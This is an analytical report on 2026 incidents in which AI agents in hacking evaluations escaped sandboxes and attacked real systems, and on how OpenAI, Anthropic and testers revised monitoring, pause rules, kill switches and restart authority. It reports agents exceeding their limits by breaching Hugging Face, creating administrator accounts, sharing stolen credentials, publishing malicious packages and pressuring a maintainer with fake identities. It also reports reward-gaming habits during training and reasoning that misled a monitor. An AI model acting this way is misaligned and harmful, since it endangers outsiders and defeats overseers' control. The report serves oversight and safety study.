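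OpenAI would lose the tasks most likely to reveal a new ability if it removed every unsolved one. A narrower remedy is to keep the hard tasks that evaluators know are solvable. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual hacking safeguards to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. During a freeze of about a month that began in April, it flagged more than 10% of its own training environments for problems including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and reinstated them only after fixing them. OpenAI is also changing its rewards so that a model can do well by reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

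### Watching a test without spoiling it

The ExploitGym agents ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had left out the classifiers that block hacking in its public products, as well as the usual instructions and the automated reviewer that customers can use in Codex. Its monitors, which examine a model's written reasoning and actions, already covered many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests involved in the incident.

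Blocking classifiers would have interfered with the measurement, but a monitor for sandbox escape attempts would not, since the agent could still try every legitimate solution. Telling an agent which systems are off limits shouldn't prevent it from solving a properly designed task either. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and Forlini notes that the company's technical report leaves out the prompt it gave the agents.

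OpenAI also says that the monitoring it had deployed by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That would put the alert no later than about July 10, but OpenAI does not say whether it would have come before agents reached the internet on July 8. The claim is plausible because many agents wrote openly in their reasoning that they were exceeding their task, though a model that did not write down its plans would be harder to catch. OpenAI also made its monitors better at recognising these behaviours as it investigated, so this incident is an easier test for them than a new one would be.

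An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On June 27, staff received an alert, identified the message board and let the test continue. Similarly, human reviewers at Anthropic sometimes dismissed correct flags about training environments as false alarms and left flawed environments in use. Monitoring also costs money. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* estimated the additional inference, meaning the computing needed to run models, at 20%. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

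### OpenAI's new network rules

The rules OpenAI set out in August place the strictest limits on high-risk work and untrusted code. They cover both direct and indirect internet access.

| | Before July 2026 | Under the August 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A container for each run | A virtual-machine sandbox for high-risk or untrusted code |
| Network limits | Vary by dataset or type of work | Enforced separately at the sandbox and across the cluster |
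| Supporting services | A shared package service with internet access | Services isolated, restricted or replaced |
| Web access for high-risk work | WebCache, if the configuration allowed it | No direct or indirect internet; a cached service where a specific workflow needs it |
| Web access for other research | WebCache, if the configuration allowed it | The cached service, including live fetching, case by case |

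Containers on the same machine share the core of its operating system, so a flaw in it can let an agent escape its container and reach the machine itself. A virtual machine adds another barrier because it has its own operating system. That barrier is incomplete, since an agent had already taken control of a virtual machine on July 9. OpenAI therefore also limits the network outside the sandbox, using gateways and separate firewalls that the agent's machine is not supposed to be able to change.

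The benefit of two network layers depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each has a 1% chance of letting an agent through. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. But if both layers allow traffic to the same package service, and an agent has a 1% chance of getting out through that service, the overall risk is still at least 1%. A second firewall would not have stopped the July escape if it had made the same exception for Artifactory. Restrictions on supporting services are therefore at least as important as a second layer.

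The cached web service needs the same scrutiny. Returning a stored page doesn't contact the outside site, but fetching a live page sends a new request, which can carry data out. OpenAI has good reason to treat live fetching as an exception, especially after agents used WebCache in May to write to Hugging Face. But OpenAI does not say who approves each exception, what evidence the researcher must provide, when the permission expires, or whether the new service blocks every kind of request that could change an outside site.

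Some of these changes were still in progress when OpenAI announced them. The company let research resume gradually under the new controls, while other work waited for further upgrades.

### Anthropic's closed clusters

Anthropic's rule is to block outbound traffic by default across whole clusters, so a new training run starts without outside connections even if the researcher who configured it forgot to close them. OpenAI's earlier restrictions varied by workload, and a run's safety depended more on someone choosing the right configuration.

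Anthropic also retired some shared internal services and tightened the sandboxes in which it trains and tests models. After the July incidents, it isolated its high-risk hacking tests more strongly. These tests now have no internet access by default, and the sandbox should permit an outside connection only to the model itself. Staff are supposed to verify this before every test. Anthropic also added a classifier that can block an attempted escape before the tool call runs, end the task and alert a person.

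Before these changes, Anthropic relied largely on each test environment's configuration to contain its models. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most tests it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. When it checked recent internal tests in August, it found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Its clusters' default-deny rule could not prevent the incidents it disclosed on July 30, because those happened in an outside tester's environment.

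Blocking direct connections can still leave an indirect route through an approved service, as it did at OpenAI. Anthropic has not published the exceptions to its own rule or explained how its training sandboxes obtain software packages, so outsiders can't tell whether an agent on one of its clusters could find a similar route.

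## Who can stop a running model, and who approves the restart?

When a network restriction fails, someone has to stop the agents, and later someone has to decide whether they can run again. Stop authority is the right to pause or end work in progress, and restart authority is the right to let it resume. A developer can reasonably give stop authority to many people, including junior staff on night duty, because a mistaken stop usually only delays work and wastes computing time. A mistaken restart brings back the original danger, so it makes sense to give restart authority to fewer people and ask them for more evidence.

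OpenAI has published much more about stopping models than about restarting them. Its on-call staff advised against stopping a hacking test on June 27, and the company has since given on-call staff a rule to follow. It has not said who let hacking tests resume on July 7, the day before agents got back onto the internet.

### The 30-minute rule

The rule depends on a monitoring system that OpenAI described on August 18, 2026. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). The detectors pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

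If the system finds that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule requires staff who are unsure to pause the work unless they can find a reason to continue. Otherwise, they could let it continue while they looked for a reason to stop it.

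Suppose, as an invented example, that OpenAI gets 100 severe alerts in a year and 5 of them are real. Within half an hour, staff confirm 2 of the real ones and show that 60 others are false, which leaves 38 unresolved. If staff stop only the confirmed breaches, 3 real ones continue. Under the 30-minute rule, they pause all 38, which stops those 3 breaches but also causes 35 needless pauses. That is worthwhile if letting a breach continue does at least 12 times as much harm as a needless pause.

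The two half-hour periods add up to an hour, and agents can do a lot in that time. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, agents obtained administrator access to the company's package service at 20:15 UTC on June 26 and had created two administrator accounts by 20:37. The same report says that on July 11 they made a Hugging Face server disclose secrets at 04:38, and credentials were on the agents' message board by 05:04. If the first alert had come only when these attacks began, staff could have taken the full hour the rule allows and been too late to prevent the accounts from being created or the credentials from being shared.

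### What "expected to" leaves open

OpenAI says its teams are "expected to pause" a flagged run, and the technical report says that staff who receive a page "have the option" to end the experiments. Some press accounts make the rule sound firmer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the procedures call for teams to pause a run immediately, and eWeek reported that the flagged process is "immediately halted".

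If an auditor found a run still going after 31 minutes, OpenAI's wording would not make clear whether the staff had broken a rule or used their discretion. An expectation can work as well as a rule if managers enforce it, but the wording also leaves unclear whether one team can pause a run when another objects, or whether a manager can overrule them all. Such disagreements matter because the research staff who answer the page may want the experiment to continue.

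The term "false positive" also leaves room for discretion. Suppose a monitor reports that an agent has scanned an internal network, and the responders confirm the scan but consider it normal for a hacking test. They have to pause the test if "false positive" covers only events that did not happen, but if it also covers harmless events, they can let the test continue, as OpenAI's responders did in June.

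The rule also depends on someone answering the page. In August, OpenAI was still working on a way to end tests automatically when staff did not respond.

### Which models the rules cover

OpenAI's August rules tie the monitoring requirement to what a model can do.

| Model | What OpenAI requires staff to monitor |
|---|---|
| Less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol | No general requirement, though OpenAI's goal is to cover all work with tools |
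| As capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, or more so | All reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools |
| Astra | All use with tools, whatever the purpose |

The strictest tier followed a decision OpenAI made on the night of August 6, after tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in Astra's coding and hacking ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had not shown that Astra met the full definition of that level, but, as with the 30-minute rule, it treated uncertainty as a reason for caution and applied stricter controls while it continued testing.

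OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments and restricted network and tool access. It also monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and the monitors could trigger a security response to interrupt risky activity.

A weakness of tiers based on capability is that someone must judge how capable a model is before the right safeguards can apply. OpenAI underestimated the model that led the July attack. A model can also become more capable during training, so a run that begins below GPT-5.6 Sol's level may pass it before anyone measures the change. If OpenAI achieves its goal of monitoring every model that uses tools, it will no longer need this judgement to decide whether to monitor a model.

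### Making a stop take effect

To stop a model completely, staff have to find every job that uses it. OpenAI began stopping test runs on July 19. By July 23, its teams had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models involved. Then they found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model from partway through training) and shut it down on July 29.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published on November 9, describes a central system for tracking and stopping research work. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, points to an alert that failed to produce the expected stop as one reason for OpenAI to revise its procedures. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how the system works:

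1. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of a job that has to stop.
2. The job's agent finishes an action and requests more output from the model.
3. The software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request.

This takes up to 35 seconds, because the software temporarily stores earlier permission checks and may rely on one that is out of date. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again, so an agent could not keep itself running by disabling it. But a fault in Control Room can also interrupt all of OpenAI's frontier research.

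Monitors can also use Control Room to pause a job themselves if the risk is high enough. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that, under OpenAI's November rules, work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet. For an escape like the one in July, this is a much stronger control than expecting staff to act within half an hour. People still choose which events trigger an automatic stop, and they can change those settings.

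Stopping a model's output does not stop programs that its agents have already started elsewhere. In July, agents installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. If OpenAI had used Control Room against them, the program could have checked about seven more times in the 35 seconds before the agents lost the ability to send commands. The program would still have been running after that.

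OpenAI had a similar problem on its own network. Early on July 20, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

### How OpenAI resumed its research

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided separately whether each kind of work could resume.

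The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments, tested them with simulated attacks and extended its monitoring. On August 18 its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold because OpenAI first wanted more evidence from smaller training runs and tests about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. One large run restarted ten days later.

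The case-by-case approach was more cautious than the July 7 restart, when hacking tests resumed after one service was repaired. Each kind of work now had to meet conditions on its sandbox, network access, instructions to the model, monitoring and review. Even lower-risk hacking tests were not cleared automatically. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the new environments first, and a significant number of Astra and hacking-related jobs were still waiting in mid-August.

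Under this system, if OpenAI approves one job by mistake, the others remain paused. But reviewers who look at each job separately can miss a danger the jobs share, such as the common package service in July. Someone therefore also has to review the shared services.

Some of these conditions are easier to check than others. An engineer can verify that a job runs in the required type of sandbox. It is harder to say when there is enough evidence that a model is behaving as intended. In its August announcement, OpenAI did not say how much evidence it would need before starting its largest run.

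OpenAI soon faced the same kind of decision again. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) describes a September 20 incident in which a research model found an indirect way out of a training sandbox and got answers from an outside chatbot. Later that month, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) that OpenAI had paused training on its latest models after a growing number of reports of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

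### Who approves a restart at OpenAI?

In its August 26 technical report, OpenAI promised a protocol for incidents in which a model misbehaves. The protocol would list the behaviours that staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorised communication between agents, and set a response for each level of severity. It would also establish who may pause or end the activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve restoration. OpenAI was therefore still clarifying who could approve a restart seven weeks after the one on July 7.

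OpenAI has since adopted or begun to adopt parts of this plan. Control Room gives staff and monitors a reliable way to carry out a stop. The guidelines that OpenAI published on September 28 address who can block a training run, and the company said it was already putting them into practice. 卜's article for a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the process. The training team first prepares a safety case. Another member of the team then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and separately assesses the risk. The training team has to respond to this report.

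Senior leaders review the result, and each can veto the run. IT之家 lists them as the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The research leaders responsible for the run are also accountable for the safety case and any incident response, and OpenAI wants this to count in their performance reviews.

The guidelines add two ways to stop a run already under way. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, staff carry out a prepared plan to pause all related runs. Acknowledging an alert only shows that someone has seen it, so what happens next still depends on the 30-minute rule.

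According to 卜 and IT之家's descriptions of OpenAI's September guidelines, the company wants a safety case before a team starts or continues a run. A paused run should therefore need a safety case that is still valid before it resumes, and any of the senior reviewers could block the restart. Neither description is more specific about who has restart authority. This would be stricter than OpenAI's process for releasing models, in which the chief executive can go ahead without the Safety Advisory Group's support.

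These vetoes apply to training runs, but the July escape happened during a capability test. Neither account describes a similar veto over restarting a test or identifies who may lift a pause under the 30-minute rule. If the staff who paused a run can restart it themselves once they feel reassured, the senior reviewers may never see the case. The public evidence shows that OpenAI has adopted stronger ways to stop a model, but not that it has decided who approves every kind of restart.

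Anyone with a veto also needs a standard for when to use it. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a related proposal under which outside auditors could halt a company's development if its safety case did not convince them. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to make judgements with no principled basis, under strong pressure to let development continue, and companies could carry on with dangerous work while appearing to have approval.

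Westover's objection is strongest when reviewers are judging whether a model is safe in general. A restart after an incident also raises narrower questions, such as whether staff have closed the route the agents used, replaced the stolen credentials and removed the agents' programs. Reviewers can check these things, and can have other agents attack the repair before approving it. The three failed connection attempts before the July 7 restart were weak evidence that no other route existed. Even a successful repair does not show that the model will behave differently the next time it finds a flaw, so the objection still applies to that question.

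Zinner asks whether the company that lost control should be the only one to decide when it is safe to try again. OpenAI had outside help investigating the July incident. It says it reviewed the investigation and the repairs through its established safety governance processes, which include the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not say that any outside organisation had to agree before work resumed.

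### Anthropic's freezes and pauses

Anthropic has also interrupted its own work several times, often to fix its training tasks. In February 2026, according to Anthropic's August account of its safety efforts, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its work, even on tasks that never mentioned one. It was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had taught the model these habits, and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the habits appeared.

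By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments (tasks with their tools and scoring) faster than it could check them. It had also found that some runs were accidentally training on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. These problems led to the freeze in April.

| What Anthropic interrupted | For how long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
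| Changes to training environments, from April 2026 | About a month | Staff re-certify every repaired environment under a new review process |
| The normal work of teams moved to security, from April | Until early summer for most teams | The team meets its exit criteria |
| Internal hacking tests of pre-release models, after the July incidents | Briefly | Stronger isolation and a classifier that blocks escape attempts |
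| Higher-risk training environments, after the July incidents | Several weeks | A similar classifier, and for some environments a manual review |

The April freeze stopped changes to the environments, but Anthropic does not say that training stopped. During the freeze, the environments' builders tested and repaired them while other teams rebuilt the review process. More than 10% of the environments in use were flagged. Because these had to be re-certified, their owners could not return them to training simply by declaring them fixed.

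Anthropic had moved product engineers to safeguards and security work, along with some researchers from training, and product teams had stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before restarting its earlier work, so a manager could not recall engineers just because a product was late. Anthropic's account does not list the criteria, so it is hard to judge how strict they were.

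Most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August. Some high-risk environments were still paused, pending either a manual review or an improved version of the classifier. Like OpenAI, Anthropic resumed the work in stages and kept the riskiest parts paused longest. It also does not say who approved each restart.

The two companies presented their pauses differently. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's pause was probably broader, because it covered all reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, but both companies found they needed to interrupt training to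 add safeguards.

### When reviewers dismiss a correct warning

A stop rule can fail if the people who check the warnings dismiss real ones, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did when automated monitors flagged flawed training environments. Anthropic tested the effect of such environments by training a model on 80 real ones in which models had cheated during training or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the original model nor any of Anthropic's publicly available models in the comparison misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment exaggerates the effect of a few wrongly dismissed flags, because Anthropic deliberately concentrated the flawed environments. But it shows that a reviewer's mistake about one task can contribute to dangerous behaviour on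 very different tasks.

Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, so a reviewer needs a better reason to let flagged work continue. OpenAI's 30-minute rule shifts the burden of proof in the same direction. Anthropic has not announced a deadline after which an environment with an unresolved flag is automatically removed from training.

The company also expects its monitoring staff to work more closely with the people who build the environments to reduce false alarms. The builders know best whether a strange result is a flaw or a legitimate solution. But they may want to keep their environments in use, so someone else should make the final decision to dismiss a flag.

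## What access do outside testers and selected customers get?

Anthropic and OpenAI let some outside testers and selected customers use models with reduced safeguards, often on computers whose network access the testers and customers control themselves. The testers use these models to measure dangerous abilities, and the customers use them to find and repair security flaws. In 2026, agents attacked real targets from a testing firm's environment that was connected to the internet by mistake, and during a British government institute's test that deliberately allowed internet access.

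### Why testers get fewer safeguards

Blocking classifiers interfere with outside testers' work just as they do with a developer's own tests of hacking ability. When Anthropic ran its public models' classifiers on transcripts of three hacking tests, the instructions alone triggered them. Anthropic reduces these safeguards for some partners who do defensive security work. The model usually keeps its safety training, though Anthropic sometimes tests a "helpful-only" version without it.

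Outside testers can build more varied scenarios than a developer could alone and give an independent view of the results, but the developer gives up some control. In the arrangement Anthropic recommends, the tester's sandbox connects only to the model's API. The developer can stop a test by refusing API requests, but it may not be able to see whether the sandbox also has an open internet connection.

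Hacking tests also encourage the behaviour that makes an open connection dangerous. Anthropic points out that these tests favour models that persist and look for ways around obstacles, and that testers run the tests many thousands of times.

### A test environment that was online by mistake

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, 2026, and began searching its test records the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three incidents among 141,006 runs. In August, while gathering records for METR, the company found a fourth incident that it had missed in its first search. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

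All four incidents happened in environments built by Irregular, the testing firm. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that there was no internet access, but did not specify which systems were off limits. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew.

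| Model | What it did | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after its intended target became unreachable | It tried to abandon the task eight times but could not |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and obtained credentials and data | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
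| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | No; it kept reasoning that it was in a simulation |
| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, after concluding that the target was real |

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the attacks. The earliest incident happened in January and went undetected for about seven months. Anthropic acknowledges that it or Irregular could have caught the problem sooner by checking the network before the tests, monitoring the tests as they ran or reading the records more thoroughly.

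The incident that Irregular reported to OpenAI on July 29 was similar. OpenAI says that a fictional target again shared its name with a real website. A model exploited a basic flaw in the real site, then found and used credentials for it. Irregular paused the tests and told OpenAI that it had fixed the environment.

Meta was the third developer affected. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access. Irregular said it was the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed. In an August 7 letter to Meta's chief executive, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how the company authorises reduced safeguards for testing.

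Three developers relied on the same firm to isolate their models, and the firm's mistake affected all three. A developer that checked only its own network would have missed the problem unless the firm or another developer warned it.

### How much was the environment to blame?

Anthropic's explanation changed between July and September. In July, the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models arguably had good reason to believe they were in a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly describes the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for tests rather than four independent model failures.

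By September, Anthropic no longer accepted the models' stated beliefs as a sufficient explanation. It reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, adding evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it usually continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

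The research model's decision to stop was also weaker evidence of good judgement than it had seemed. In reruns from the point where it had originally stopped, the model stopped again only about 5% of the time.

Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if Irregular's machines had been offline as intended. But these findings mean that a developer can't rely on the model's judgement as a backup when a tester makes a mistake.

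METR agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and a wide range of transcripts. As of early December, it does not appear to have published its findings. In October, METR published a different review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report, so it can't establish what happened in Irregular's tests.

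### When internet access was deliberate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on two simulated networks, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test's scope, 19 in total by AISI's count.

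| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 exceeded its scope in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts and other material that earlier agents had left online. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. The percentages are therefore less reliable as a guide to how either model would behave outside these tests.

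In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. It had judged the risk of this access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent broke out of it, but it did not protect outsiders, because the agents could reach them through a connection AISI had allowed. Willison was not surprised that agents with open internet access and no hacking classifiers attacked real targets.

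According to OpenAI, the instructions were also incomplete. AISI had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and which systems were off limits, but not how they could use the internet. Some prompts also contained errors that led agents to believe they could not solve the task within its scope. But agents also exceeded their scope in some runs where the instructions were correct.

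AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the activity began. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Monitoring designed for the test could have blocked the actions or raised an alarm earlier. OpenAI learned of the incident from AISI on August 3.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. AISI now requires a justification for it, and has been adding finer network controls and real-time monitoring. In October, AISI (2026) argued that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

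Later experiments support that position. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar behaviour, but to a lesser degree.

### Anthropic's conditions for testers

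Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its pre-release models after the July incidents. It resumed them by the end of August under a set of practices for organisations that test these models with reduced hacking safeguards. Anthropic sets out the main ones:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. It can connect only to the model's API, and the tester keeps the API keys outside it.
- The tester verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
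- Under close human supervision, the model looks for flaws in the sandbox and then tries to escape. It has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- The tester confirms that every task is solvable in principle.
- Every prompt states the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

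Anthropic asked testers to commit to the practices as a whole, and by September it described them as requirements for partners. The individual items are worded less firmly, mostly as things a tester "should" do. Two are only recommendations: testers should "ideally" run the escape attempts inside a second sandbox and continue them at length before a large evaluation. Anthropic has also committed to following the practices in its own tests.

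The public list does not cover how Anthropic checks that testers comply, or what happens if they don't. Contracts may cover this, but ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* notes that public reporting has not disclosed the relevant terms. In August, OpenAI announced a review of how it assesses testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and of its rules on isolation, credentials, monitoring and when to stop. The announcement listed these topics but not specific practices like those Anthropic has published.

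Checking the network would have been the most direct protection in Irregular's tests. An attempt to contact an outside address would have shown that the machines were online, whether or not a model misbehaved. Waiting for misbehaviour is a poor way to find such a mistake. Anthropic's first review found incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who watched 100 trial runs would have had about a 0.4% chance of seeing an incident. The rate may have been much higher among runs that had internet access, but Anthropic has not disclosed how many did.

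The same check would not have helped AISI, because its connection was intentional. Better instructions and monitoring were more relevant there.

Anthropic advises testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network and the model can get online, the instruction still applies, but the description is false and may lead the model to conclude that the internet it sees is simulated.

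A clear boundary is still a weak defence if the task can't be solved within it. Anthropic later simulated exercises that could only be solved outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary tests, because another model was trying to provoke bad behaviour. They still explain why Anthropic has a rule on solvable tasks as well as one on boundaries.

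As a further safeguard, testers could let a model end the run and report that it is stuck. In the January incident, the early Opus 4.6 model tried eight times to abandon its exercise after the target disappeared. This option would not restrain a model that continued anyway, but it would take little effort to add and might have prevented that incident.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by it, which matters for the last condition on Anthropic's list. When Anthropic ran one of its after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. It flagged about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning. A tester who follows Anthropic's advice to monitor the model's reasoning should therefore also check the model's actions separately. In a sealed test, a simple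 rule could end the run at the first connection to an unexpected address, whatever the model's explanation.

### When a test needs the internet

Anthropic allows exceptions to its rule against internet access. For a pre-release model, it works with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that go out of scope. In its published practices, Anthropic does not define "reliably", say who makes the final decision, or say that the test must be run offline or cancelled if they cannot.

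The choice is difficult because a closed test may underestimate what a real attacker could do with online tools. Testers have several ways to get part of that realism:

| Approach | What the tester gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Live internet | Conditions close to a real attack | Agents can affect outsiders before anyone stops them |
| A short list of allowed sites | Useful tools with fewer destinations | An allowed site may offer more than the tester intended |
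| Tools stored in advance | Realistic tools without a connection | The agent can't get an unforeseen tool |
| A simulated internet | Dangerous actions affect nothing real | The model may notice and behave differently |

The second approach failed in a test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. ComplexDiscovery reports that Frontier Security, a US testing firm, had allowed access to GitHub for maintaining software packages, and the model used it to find the test's answers. Kimi K3 didn't attack anyone, but the result no longer measured the ability being tested. Because the model's weights are public, a firm can test it without asking Moonshot for access, so Moonshot has less opportunity to impose conditions like Anthropic's.

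*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests that AISI ran in September, before GPT-6 Astra's public release and with its hacking classifiers off. Other models simulated the whole scenario, so none of GPT-6 Astra's actions reached the real world. AISI found that it took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

A model that recognises a simulation may act more recklessly than it would online, so a simulated result can overstate the danger. The result can also understate the danger if the simulated network lacks opportunities that the real one offers. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence, because models can mistake real people for simulated ones. A simulation seems the better first step for measuring whether a model will exceed its limits. Live access is easier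 to justify for a narrower question that a simulation can't answer.

### The same model with different safeguards

With selective release, developers give some customers part of the access that testers get. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. HEAL Security's *UK gov's Mythos AI tests help separate cybersecurity threat from hype* reports that the company limited the model to selected "critical industry partners" to give them time to prepare for its hacking abilities. This was staged access, in which a small group gets a capable model first and wider access depends on what the developer learns and which safeguards it can add.

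Anthropic later offered one model in two forms. Its November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes Fable as the generally available version, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A bank's security team might use Mythos to work out how an attacker could exploit a flaw in the bank's software, a task that Fable's classifiers might block.

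| Who uses the model | Hacking safeguards | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| Public customers, through Fable | Strong | An ordinary account |
| Approved organisations, through Mythos | Reduced | Anthropic accepts the organisation |
| Testers of pre-release models | Reduced | The tester commits to Anthropic's testing practices |

Splitting the model this way lets Anthropic release it without giving everyone the same hacking help. But accepting an organisation doesn't mean its network has been checked. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, which ran without hacking safeguards, as did the models in the July tests. So partners had begun using such models before Anthropic published rules for containing them.

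OpenAI also gives approved users more help with security work. When it introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, individuals could apply by verifying their identity and companies could request access for whole teams. Researchers who needed more capable or permissive models could join a separate programme by invitation. Trusted Access for Cyber could therefore reach many more defenders, including people who work alone, than Anthropic could when it originally limited access to selected partners. An identity check makes deliberate misuse easier to trace, but it doesn't show whether a person's agent runs in a secure sandbox.

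### Do defenders gain enough to justify the risk?

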